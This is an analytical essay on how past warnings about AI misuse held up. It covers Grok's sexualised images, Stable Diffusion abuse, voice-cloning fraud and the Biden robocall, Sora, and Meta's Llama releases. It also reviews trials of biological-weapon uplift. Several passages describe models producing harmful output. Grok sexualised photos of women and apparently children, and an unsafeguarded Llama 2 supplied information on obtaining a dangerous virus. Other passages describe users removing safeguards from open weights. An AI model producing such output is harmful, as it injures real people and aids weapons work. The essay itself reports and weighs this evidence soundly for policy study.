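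A much larger case began in the last days of 2025, when users of X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to sexualise photographs of women and in some cases children. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group did not establish how many of the adults had consented, so its estimate does not measure the number of adult victims.

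X first limited the feature to paying users, then said in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British media regulator, Ofcom, had opened a formal investigation of X. California's attorney general began an inquiry, and the European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January under the European Union's law on online platforms. X could have restricted the feature from the start, but did so only after a public outcry and pressure from several governments.

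### Political fakes and artists

The predictions about politics were less accurate. After the 2024 elections, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, identified 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had changed any result. Sayash Kapoor, who led the earlier study of open models, and Arvind Narayanan, both computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in about half the cases, and thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Both studies covered cases that somebody had noticed, and included recorded speech and video as well as still pictures. They are good evidence against a decisive effect on those elections, but can't rule out a gradual loss of trust in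 genuine photographs.

Image generators did harm artists, but people who issued warnings in 2022 said little about the economic harm. OpenAI did list economic effects among DALL-E 2's risks, according to a summary in Year 2049's *DALL·E 2*. Artists complained that users were requesting pictures "in the style of" named painters such as Greg Rutkowski, and Stability made such requests harder in version 2.0. Three economists, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, later found that after image generators appeared, job posts for image-making work on a large freelance site fell by about 17% relative to less exposed kinds of work. That figure measures demand on one site, not artists' total income. The courts have been less helpful to those who object to the training itself. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected most of a claim against Stability by the picture agency Getty Images.

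### How much depended on open weights

Open weights probably mattered most in the creation of sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation reported in 2023 that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them. Unlike OpenAI with DALL-E 2, Stability could not see these users' requests or close their accounts.

Stable Diffusion's share of abuse cases may overstate how much it differed from DALL-E 2. In a 2024 submission, Stability AI claimed that its models underlay up to 80% of all AI-generated imagery. If so, we would expect Stable Diffusion to turn up in most cases of abuse even if its users were no more likely to abuse it than users of other generators. Better evidence of a difference is that users could remove Stable Diffusion's safeguards, whereas DALL-E 2's seem to have worked. Casper and colleagues, who were critical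 of OpenAI, knew of no clear case in which anyone had got DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive pictures.

The Swift and Grok cases both involved company-run services, so keeping a model's weights private does not prevent abuse unless the company also uses its control to stop it. Grok was in one respect worse than a model on a home computer, because it was built into a social network and published its pictures to a large audience. But X could switch the feature off for everyone, and governments knew whom to pressure. Many other cases cannot be traced to either a company-run service or a model on a home computer. Fortune noted that some websites selling sexual fakes reveal little about who runs them or what technology they use.

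Some of this abuse would have happened without any of these models. People were using a Telegram bot to sexualise pictures of women before the models appeared, and Casper and his co-authors cited an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were already pornographic. They accepted that offensive image generators were probably inevitable, but "not this soon". Stable Diffusion came out less than five months after DALL-E 2, and many other groups could have paid $600,000 for something similar. Stability's decision therefore probably brought the harm forward by some months or a few years. That difference was important for people whose pictures were faked in that time, and a delay would also have given legislators and police longer to prepare.

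OpenAI may share some of the responsibility. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued that OpenAI's paper showed competitors that such a model was possible and roughly how to build one, and that its report on risks barely mentioned imitators. OpenAI had acknowledged part of this problem, in a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces, by saying that the preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in related technology. Google also helped competitors by describing Imagen's design and training in detail, although it withheld the code. Restricting their own models could not stop another company from publishing one.

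Open weights did much less to increase political fakes or competition for artists. Propagandists had easier methods, and company-run generators compete with illustrators just as open ones do.

### Why critics seldom count these warnings

Warnings about sexual images made with image generators were specific and identified the likely victims, and watchdogs confirmed much of the harm within a year or two. People who argue that AI alarms have a poor record usually start with GPT-2 and rarely mention image generators, probably because this example doesn't help their case.

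The charge of crying wolf is mostly aimed at people who fear extinction or loss of control, so critics can fairly exclude the warnings about image generators. But then they should also exclude the warning about GPT-2, since it too was about misuse.

Some of the people who warned about image generators were also involved in debates about other AI risks. OpenAI lists Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, as a contributor to DALL-E 2. Casper and his co-authors published their essay on a forum where many readers worry about existential risk, and said that rapid imitation would be more dangerous with more powerful systems. According to DataGuidance, Eshoo cited Stable Diffusion in an October 2022 letter about AI and biological threats, her second to the same offices. Any judgment of these people's record should count the warnings they got right as well as the ones they got wrong.

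Publicity probably explains some of the neglect. The GPT-2 warning had a memorable phrase and a clear anticlimax, while Google gave its reasons for withholding Imagen in the last pages of a technical paper. The harm from image generators built up through thousands of separate cases. Most of the victims had good reason to avoid attention, and the public can't lawfully inspect the worst of the evidence. Defenders of the warnings can be selective as well. The people who foresaw the sexual images also expected political fakes to be a serious problem, and the 2024 elections gave that prediction little support.

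## Warnings about voice and video generators and what followed

Voice cloning uses a computer to speak new words in a particular person's voice. In January 2023 Microsoft described a cloning system called VALL-E but did not release it. The same month ElevenLabs, a start-up, opened a public test in which anyone could clone a voice. Meta and OpenAI later withheld cloning systems too. We can therefore compare developers that withheld voice cloning with a competitor that sold it, which was not possible with GPT-2.

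### What the developers withheld

| System | Announced | Speech needed | Misuse named | Condition for wider use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E (Microsoft) | January 2023 | 3 seconds | Impersonation, fooling voice identification | Speaker's approval and a detector of synthetic speech |
| Voicebox (Meta) | June 2023 | 2 seconds | Misuse in general | None |
| Sora (OpenAI), which makes video | February 2024 | Not applicable | Misinformation, hateful and sexual content, copies of celebrities | Outside testing, filters and detection tools, with no pass mark |
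| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | March 2024 | 15 seconds | Impersonation, especially in an election year | Proof of the speaker's consent and a list of blocked voices |
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft) | June 2024 | 3 seconds | As for VALL-E | As for VALL-E |

In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) treated speech almost like text. They used an audio compression program to turn ten seconds of speech into a grid of 6,000 numbers. Their model, VALL-E, was trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks to predict these numbers, much as GPT-2 predicted words. Given a three-second recording and a new sentence, it spoke the sentence in the recorded voice, and could keep the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room.

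In one test, listeners found VALL-E's speech about as natural as real recordings. They rated its similarity to the speaker 3.81 out of 5, compared with 4.29 for the real person. It also dropped or repeated some words and did worse with accents. Wang and colleagues mentioned impersonation in a short paragraph at the end of the paper and suggested that someone could build a detector. The condition about the speaker's approval comes from Microsoft's project page, *VALL-E Family*.

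Microsoft claimed "human parity" for VALL-E 2, meaning that the system's speech scored higher than the real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity. It cautioned that the claim applied only to two sets of test recordings. The headline of Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* added that, according to scientists, the system was "too dangerous to release". GPT-2 had received much the same headline five years earlier. On its page about the system, Microsoft calls VALL-E 2 purely a research project and says it has no plans to offer it to the public. It lists the risks of misuse there, but does not give them as the reason or call the system too dangerous to release.

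Meta was more explicit about its reason, saying in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) that it was withholding the model and code "because of the potential risks of misuse". The Independent noted that Meta did not point to specific harms. Voicebox worked in six languages and was clearer than VALL-E, with a word error rate of 1.9% compared with VALL-E's 5.9%. Meta published its method and built a classifier to tell Voicebox's output from real speech, but this gave no assurance about clones made with other companies' tools.

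OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) gave the clearest conditions for broad deployment of voice cloning. It said a service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice and block voices too similar to those of prominent people. OpenAI also recommended that banks stop using voice recognition to let customers into their accounts.

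OpenAI was withholding only one function of Voice Engine, the ability to copy a new voice, which it had limited to a few partners. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023, using the voices of professional actors. One group of doctors used the copying function to restore the speech of a young patient with a brain tumour, working from a video made for a school project. Withholding the function means giving up some benefits of this kind.

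Sora could turn a written description into a video up to a minute long. OpenAI first gave it to selected artists and to red-teamers, specialists who try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI said in *Sora* that once the model was in a product, a filter would reject requests for "celebrity likeness, or the IP of others" (IP is intellectual property, such as film characters). The company also said it could not predict every abuse and would have to learn from real use.

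### ElevenLabs and the Biden robocall

Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* reported that people began abusing ElevenLabs' tool within days. 4chan users shared clips in which the actress Emma Watson seemed to read from *Mein Kampf*. Fortune (2023) described another in which Bill Gates seemed to say that the Covid vaccine causes AIDS. ElevenLabs tweeted that it had been a "Crazy weekend" and acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases, Vice reported.

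International Business Times listed three possible safeguards that ElevenLabs asked the public about: requiring payment details or identity documents, making users read out a set text to show that they had a right to the voice, or approving each request by hand. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reported that ElevenLabs blamed free anonymous accounts and began by limiting cloning to paying customers. The company also promised a tool for checking whether a clip came from its system, and said it could trace any clip to a user. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies faked media, told Fortune that tracing the creators would not mitigate the harm.

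A good example came a year later, in January 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The voice-fraud company Pindrop identified ElevenLabs' technology in the recording. According to Fortune (2024), ElevenLabs suspended the user's account after someone traced the audio to its creator, but by then the calls had gone out. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, so the calls didn't decide the result, though they may have kept some voters at home.

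Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted commissioning the calls and said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him $6 million under rules against falsifying caller ID. A telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count. His lawyers had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it. The acquittal is therefore weak evidence of how courts will treat cloned voices in general.

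Less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC also ruled that AI-generated voices in robocalls count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* slightly overstates the ruling when it says the regulator made such voices in robocalls illegal. The ruling binds callers and puts no duty on companies that sell cloning software.

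### What the fraud figures can show

The Federal Trade Commission warned in a 2023 post that criminals could use voice clones for "imposter scams, extortion, and financial fraud" (quoted in Recorded Future, 2023). The FTC's statistics on impostor scams, which people often cite to support this warning, are poor evidence about cloning because they include fake officials, fake technical support and fraudulent emails, and do not separate out the cases that involved a synthetic voice. Americans reported losing about $2.6 billion to impostor scams of all kinds in 2022, $2.7 billion in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024.

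The FTC's figures for telephone fraud by people posing as friends or relatives come closer to the scam people usually have in mind, in which a grandchild seems to ring in distress. For 2022 the agency had about 5,100 such reports, with losses of around $11 million, less than half a per cent of the year's losses from all impostor scams. These figures mostly predate cheap voice cloning, so they are better as a baseline than as a measure of harm from AI.

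Even a separate count of voice-clone fraud would be unreliable. Many victims never report the fraud, and those who do may not know that software produced the voice. The count could also include calls that involved no clone, because a frightened parent on a bad line may mistake a stranger's sobbing for their child's and later conclude that the voice was cloned. Investigators seldom have a recording to examine.

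Individual cases are better documented. Early in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which, according to the police, all the other participants were fakes. That is more than twice the 2022 figure for the whole United States for telephone fraud by people posing as friends or relatives. The theft shows that faked video calls can seriously harm a company, but not that they are common. Public accounts don't establish which software the thieves used, so the case can't be blamed on a particular developer's release.

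Some of this fraud also predates the systems in the table. Recorded Future found forum posts from as early as 2015 in which criminals discussed voice cloning, although the first posts did not mention AI. In 2019 an insurer reported that thieves had used software to imitate a German executive's voice and obtained €220,000 from a British energy company. Microsoft and OpenAI were therefore right that people would use cloning for impersonation. The available statistics don't show how much the newer tools have added to this fraud.

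### Sora after the preview

OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December 2024, almost ten months after the preview (Crouse, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora*). OpenAI said it had meanwhile consulted hundreds of artists and film-makers from more than 60 countries and had outsiders test the model for risks. At first the company let only some users make videos from pictures of real people. The release was fairly orderly and roughly followed the plan of February 2024.

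OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a social media app in which people could scan their faces and allow others to put them in videos. OpenAI required consent from living people but allowed videos of dead celebrities, and it expected owners of film and cartoon characters to opt out if they objected. Users soon filled the app with videos of both. Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her videos of her late father, the actor Robin Williams. In October OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. The actor Bryan Cranston found that users had copied his face and voice without his permission, despite the consent rule. OpenAI expressed regret, tightened its controls and told the owners of characters that they would get more say.

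OpenAI had named both problems 19 months earlier, when it said its filter would reject celebrity likenesses and other people's intellectual property. The same precaution suited the new model, which posed the same risk and was more realistic, though OpenAI could argue that its promise concerned only the first Sora. By then it was also competing for the attention of a mass audience, and a feed full of famous characters helped attract it.

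The Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). iAfrica reported that downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. But by January downloads had fallen by 45%, and on 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. The Disney deal collapsed before any money changed hands.

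When OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, a spokesperson told Engadget that demand for computing power was growing and that the research team would concentrate on robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Nothing suggests that OpenAI closed it because the warnings had proved right. The app went offline on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the last day of developer access. The closure doesn't help people whose faces appear in videos already circulating. In *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, a repost of Field (2026), the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported complaints from civil-society groups that victims had no redress for continuing harms.

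### Whether withholding by one firm makes a difference

At the time of the Biden robocall, Microsoft and Meta were withholding their voice-cloning systems and OpenAI had not yet announced its own. The calls went ahead anyway because ElevenLabs sold the voice cloning Kramer needed. When OpenAI announced two months later that it would hold back Voice Engine, Fortune (2024) noted that several start-ups already sold voice cloning. Publishing the methods also helped imitators, as it had with Imagen. By August 2023, an independent developer had released an open imitation of a later variant of VALL-E.

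Withholding probably still prevented some casual misuse, though nobody has measured how much. A determined fraudster will pay a small fee for a rival's tool, but a teenager who wants to embarrass a classmate may not bother. The first days of ElevenLabs' test, when cloning was free and anonymous, suggest that many people will try such a tool for fun. BGR was concerned about such casual misuse when it argued against adding cloning to ChatGPT, whose audience was far larger than any start-up's.

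OpenAI has since come closest to releasing a withheld capability under the conditions it had set. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced in December 2025 broader access to Custom Voices, though still only for "eligible customers". To copy a voice, a customer must upload a recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent, and OpenAI rejects the request if the speaker does not match the sample. This meets the first condition OpenAI set in March 2024. Its instructions to developers do not mention the second, a list of blocked voices. OpenAI can fairly say that it set these conditions for broad deployment, and that selling to approved customers falls short of that. Custom Voices uses newer models, so OpenAI has released the capability but not Voice Engine itself.

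Microsoft did something similar. It had no plans to release VALL-E 2, but from late 2023 it offered approved customers a voice-cloning service called Personal Voice, which also requires recorded consent. Meta set no condition for releasing Voicebox, so its later conduct can't be checked against one.

Some other sellers did not adopt the same checks. In March 2025 the American magazine Consumer Reports found that four of six cloning products, including ElevenLabs', had no effective way to confirm a speaker's consent. Such products also weaken OpenAI's safeguard, since a forger could use one to produce the consent sentence in the victim's voice. xAI now tells customers to "Upload an audio sample and immediately start using it", although it offers the service only in the United States, excluding Illinois.

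A bank that followed OpenAI's advice to stop relying on voice recognition would be safer whichever company's cloning tool a thief used. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity. OpenAI had issued its warning almost sixteen months earlier, and cloning tools had been on sale the whole time.

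## Warnings about Meta's Llama models and the evidence on biological misuse

In June 2023 Meta withheld its voice-cloning system Voicebox because people might misuse it. A month later it published the weights of a language model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. US senators, protesters and biosecurity researchers objected to Meta's handling of the Llama models. At first the critics mostly feared fraud and abuse, but as language models improved, their main concern became biological weapons. Researchers have tested the concern about biological weapons in controlled experiments, which nobody did for most of the other warnings of the period.

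### From a research release to open weights

Meta announced the first Llama models on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that they matched or beat much larger models, including GPT-3, on benchmarks. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that researchers without much computing power needed such models to study problems like bias and false statements. Meta considered applications for access case by case and, "to prevent misuse", allowed only non-commercial research. These were base models, so Meta had not trained them to refuse harmful requests.

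On 3 March somebody posted a download link for the model on 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove those on private computers. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness, and Guzman (2023) reported in Fortune that Meta would continue its open research. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the leak had produced the worst possible result, because most of the public still had little access to the model but any malicious actor who looked for it could get it.

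Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote that nobody knew everything these models could do, so each additional model in circulation added to the chance of "someone discovering a genuinely dangerous feature". He was warning about the growing number of releases and did not claim that Llama itself was dangerous.

On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked whether Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, how many researchers it had approved, and whether it had a policy on when to keep a model private. They did not ask Meta to withdraw Llama, which was no longer possible. They accepted that open models let outsiders find flaws and help prevent a few companies from dominating AI, but thought that, for now, developers who kept control of a model could respond better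 to abuse.

Zuckerberg declined to comment, according to VentureBeat, but told his staff he was still committed to open research. On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 and allowed commercial use. The Fortune article *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) highlighted a licence condition aimed at competitors, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

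Meta published more about safety this time. It released a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests, and reported that over 350 people had tried to make the models produce harmful output. It also tested whether the models could help produce weapons, and called the findings marginal. This partly answered the senators' complaint that Meta had documented very little, but it didn't resolve their concern about control, because anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

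According to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), people protested outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023 to demand that the company stop publishing model weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". Their organiser, Holly Elmore, said that Meta, unlike other leading laboratories, planned to continue. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, a repost from IEEE Spectrum, included the opposing view that people can only trust AI if its developers work in the open.

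The protesters were right that a release is irreversible, as the leak had already shown. Their claim that the models were unsafe is harder to assess because they didn't name a specific dangerous ability. They were partly worried about later, stronger models, and Meta soon released some, starting with Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

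### How Meta and LeCun answered

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for openness, telling the New York Times in May 2023 that the open platform would win. He also said that nobody can stop people from creating false or dangerous material, but that its spread can be stopped.

The second argument works fairly well for propaganda, because social networks can remove posts and close accounts. It works less well for a phishing email, which never passes through a social network. It hardly applies to weapons, because someone who gets help making one does not need to publish anything.

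In October 2023 LeCun signed an open letter organised by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The signatories rejected the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society from large-scale harm, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" (quoted in New America's *Responsible Use*). They thought openness would let more security experts examine the models. This does help to find faults, but the people who find them can't repair every copy.

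Zuckerberg made the fullest case for open models in an essay that accompanied Llama 3.1. He compared closed AI to the proprietary versions of Unix, an older operating system that lost ground to the free Linux. According to *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (Bender, 2026), he argued that if only Meta used Llama, it would do no better than the companies behind those versions of Unix. On safety, he said critics should compare a model's help with what people can quickly find through a search engine. He expected governments and large institutions to keep criminals in check, because these organizations could run the same models on far more computers. He also thought secrecy would not keep American models from China, whose spies could steal the weights.

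The argument about computers holds only if defence depends mainly on having more of them. That may be true of filtering spam, but it is doubtful for an epidemic, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months however many computers a government owns.

Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, was blunter. He told a Fortune conference that a world in which companies enclosed AI behind an API was "ridiculous" to him, as Hays (2024) reported. But Zuckerberg had said in an April 2024 interview that Meta would not release a model openly if its abilities changed so much that doing so was irresponsible.

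Meta made this more definite in a February 2025 policy, twenty months after the senators had asked for one. It said it would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and would stop developing a model that made such an attack possible when nothing else could. The policy set no numerical threshold, and Meta would judge the evidence itself.

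### Fraud, propaganda and military use

The senators' letter listed spam, fraud, malicious software, privacy violations and harassment as risks. As their best evidence, they reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, whereas Llama wrote it. This showed that Llama had fewer safeguards, as one would expect of a base model, but not that anyone had used it for this kind of fraud.

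The letter also described two actual uses of Llama. Some people had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Researchers at Stanford University had used it to build a chatbot called Alpaca, but soon took their demonstration offline, partly because it gave false answers. Neither case involved a crime. Most of the senators' examples of serious abuse came from Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT was a closed service. Their warning about fraud was a forecast, since they wrote only that such use was "easy to imagine".

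Better evidence of misuse came in September 2025, when the security company Recorded Future reported that a Russian influence network was using modified Llama 3 models to write propaganda articles for fake news sites. The network ran the models itself, so no supplier could watch its requests or close its account. Critics of open weights had expected this kind of misuse. However, the network could have used another open model, and the finding doesn't show that its articles persuaded many readers. There is no reliable count of ordinary spam and fraud cases involving Llama.

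The best-known case of foreign military use became public in November 2024. The Ghanaian Times, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, carried a Reuters report about six Chinese researchers from three institutions. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. In a paper that June, the researchers described adapting a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a military tool meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. They did not say whether the army had put it into service.

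Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its rules. It had no practical way to enforce that ban against a foreign army, which shows how weak a licence is. Meta also called the role of a single outdated American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. This is a fairly good argument about marginal risk, because the version of Llama was small and more than a year old, and Chinese companies were publishing capable models of their own. Profit by Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, another copy of the report, quotes William Hannas of CSET, who saw no way to keep China out because its best scientists worked so closely with American ones.

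Chinese military researchers did adapt Llama, but nothing in the public record suggests that this made China's army stronger. Later that month, Meta relaxed its ban on military use to allow it by US government agencies, as the Singapore research institute RSIS (2025) noted.

### What to compare an open model with

Whether Llama made any of these harms worse depends on what it is compared with. In July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1, the US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The report defined their marginal risk as the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technologies.

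This definition compares an open model with both a closed model and other sources of information, and the two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an open model explains a dangerous procedure that a closed model refuses to discuss. The open model looks worse than the closed one, but if the same explanation is available in university libraries, the open model may add little to what a determined person could already do. A release adds to the danger only if the model helps more than other sources do and the safeguards on a closed version would have prevented that help.

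NTIA concluded that the evidence in 2024 did not justify the restrictions on open weights that the protesters had demanded, but did not rule out restrictions on future models. It advised the government to keep collecting and evaluating evidence and to be ready to act.

### The biology experiments

The first experiment on Llama itself took place in 2023, soon after Meta released Llama 2. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people, ranging from novices to graduate students in biology, to find out how a terrorist could obtain a dangerous virus. The participants spent one to three hours questioning two versions of the largest Llama 2 model, one with Meta's safeguards and one without, and made their supposed intentions obvious.

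The safeguarded version almost always refused to help, while the unsafeguarded version nearly always tried, although it often gave false information. No participant obtained everything an attacker would need, but one came very close. When the researchers questioned the unsafeguarded model themselves, they found it could supply all the missing information if asked the right questions.

Gopal and colleagues compared an open model with a well-guarded closed one, so they could show that the safeguards made a difference. They had no group that used only the internet, and therefore could not show that the model helped people more than the internet alone. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) counted their experiment among several that left this question open. Gopal and colleagues' own test has a further weakness, because experts who already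 know the answers are better than novices at asking the right questions and spotting mistakes.

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection and argued that a model can be dangerous without revealing anything secret, because it can save people time and make a difficult project look feasible. This is plausible, but they could have tested it by measuring how far a comparison group got in the same few hours without the model.

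They wrote that current models had arguably not yet reached the point at which open release does more harm than good, but added, "Future models will." They gave no date and no test for recognising such a model. They proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to protect them from theft, should have to pay for any catastrophe that follows and carry insurance against it.

Later studies added a comparison group that had only the internet. The research organisation RAND published one in January 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), and OpenAI published its own trial the same month. Meta tested Llama 3 and reported the result in the model's technical paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured performance in the laboratory rather than at a desk.

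| Study | Participants | What they did | Result with a model, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of three | Planned an attack | No measurable change in risk |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Answered questions about five stages of an attack | Accuracy 0.88 points higher out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students; neither statistically significant |
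| Meta, Llama 3 | Teams of two with little or moderate training | Planned a chemical or biological attack in six hours | No significant improvement |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% |

RAND gave its teams four scenarios. For each, one team had one chatbot and another team had a different one, as Walsh (2024) explained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Experts then judged the plans. According to DailyAI, the teams with chatbots produced slightly less viable plans than the teams without them, and no team produced a workable one. With so few teams, one unusually good or bad team could change the result. Walsh thought RAND overstated its finding when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because it had tested only planning.

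OpenAI's trial is relevant to open weights because the biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, which is roughly what an open model without safeguards offers. They gained more than the students, who used the ordinary version, but the two groups also differed in training. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". It admitted that a trial of 100 people could detect only very large effects, and it had switched off tools such as web browsing that might have made the model more useful.

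Meta's own test is the most relevant to its releases. Meta gave the model web search, a collection of scientific papers and the ability to run code, which avoided one of the weaknesses of OpenAI's trial. Based on the result, Meta judged that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing chemical or biological attacks. But the paper doesn't give the number of teams or their scores, so outsiders can't tell how large an effect the test could have missed and have to trust Meta, which wanted to release the model.

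All of these tests measured what people could write down. Hong and colleagues instead gave novices access to a laboratory and five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus, without using a dangerous one. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. None was a Llama model, so the trial is better evidence about the fear about language models in general than about Meta's releases.

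Four people with the models and five without them completed the core sequence of three tasks. The specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed by the researchers had expected 27% of people with the models and 12% of those without them to complete it. They overestimated both how easy the work was and how much the models would help. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These findings count against the more confident warnings about novices using chatbots.

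However, nine successes are too few to rule out a useful effect. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with the models also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was on a task that 68.8% of them completed, compared with 55.3% of people without the models. That difference fell just short of statistical significance.

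Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the interval's upper limit makes a very large effect of those models on those tasks unlikely.

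The trial left out several obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. On the other hand, the novices could work only four hours a day, and most had little practice getting good answers from a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several AI developers, helped fund the study. It could advise on the design but had no authority over it.

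*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the same month, had a very different result. It tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with access to language models had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The two findings are compatible, because a model can answer a question correctly without teaching anyone to handle equipment. Together they suggest that tests done at a computer are a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory.

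### Why one generation's result does not settle the next

None of the four studies in the table found a statistically significant improvement on its main measure, although the experiment with computer problems did find a significant one. The null results are good evidence against the claim that Llama 2 or GPT-4 made biological attacks easy. They are much weaker evidence about later models, partly because later models know more.

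A difficult project fails if any one of its steps fails. Suppose it has four steps, and a novice has an 80% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 1% chance with the last. The chance of completing all four is

0.80³ × 0.01 ≈ 0.5%.

A model that raises the first three chances to 95% increases this to about 0.9%. No affordable trial would detect such a small change, although the model helps with most of the work. If its successor also raises the chance on the last step to 30%, the total jumps to about 26%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a large effect can come right after a series of null results, and how a model can improve greatly at the easy steps without making the whole project much more feasible. For this reason, Hong and colleagues recorded how far people got as well as whether they finished. The group with the models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked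 stages.

Open weights create a further problem because other people can later train the model on new material or connect it to better tools, and a test at the time of release does not cover those changes. Hong and colleagues similarly warn against treating their result as a worst case. Since their trial, other developers have released systems specialised in biology that make fewer mistakes.

Null results also go out of date, because open models follow closed ones fairly quickly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that open models were only a few months behind the best models in cybersecurity. If the gap is similar in biology, then once a closed model gives novices real help, governments will have a few months to prepare before an open model can do the same. During 2025 several developers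 had already said they could not rule out such help from their own models. Nobody has shown that any Llama model can provide it. The forecast by Gopal and colleagues therefore remains unresolved, and will stay so until somebody specifies what result would confirm it.

### Meta and Anthropic in 2026

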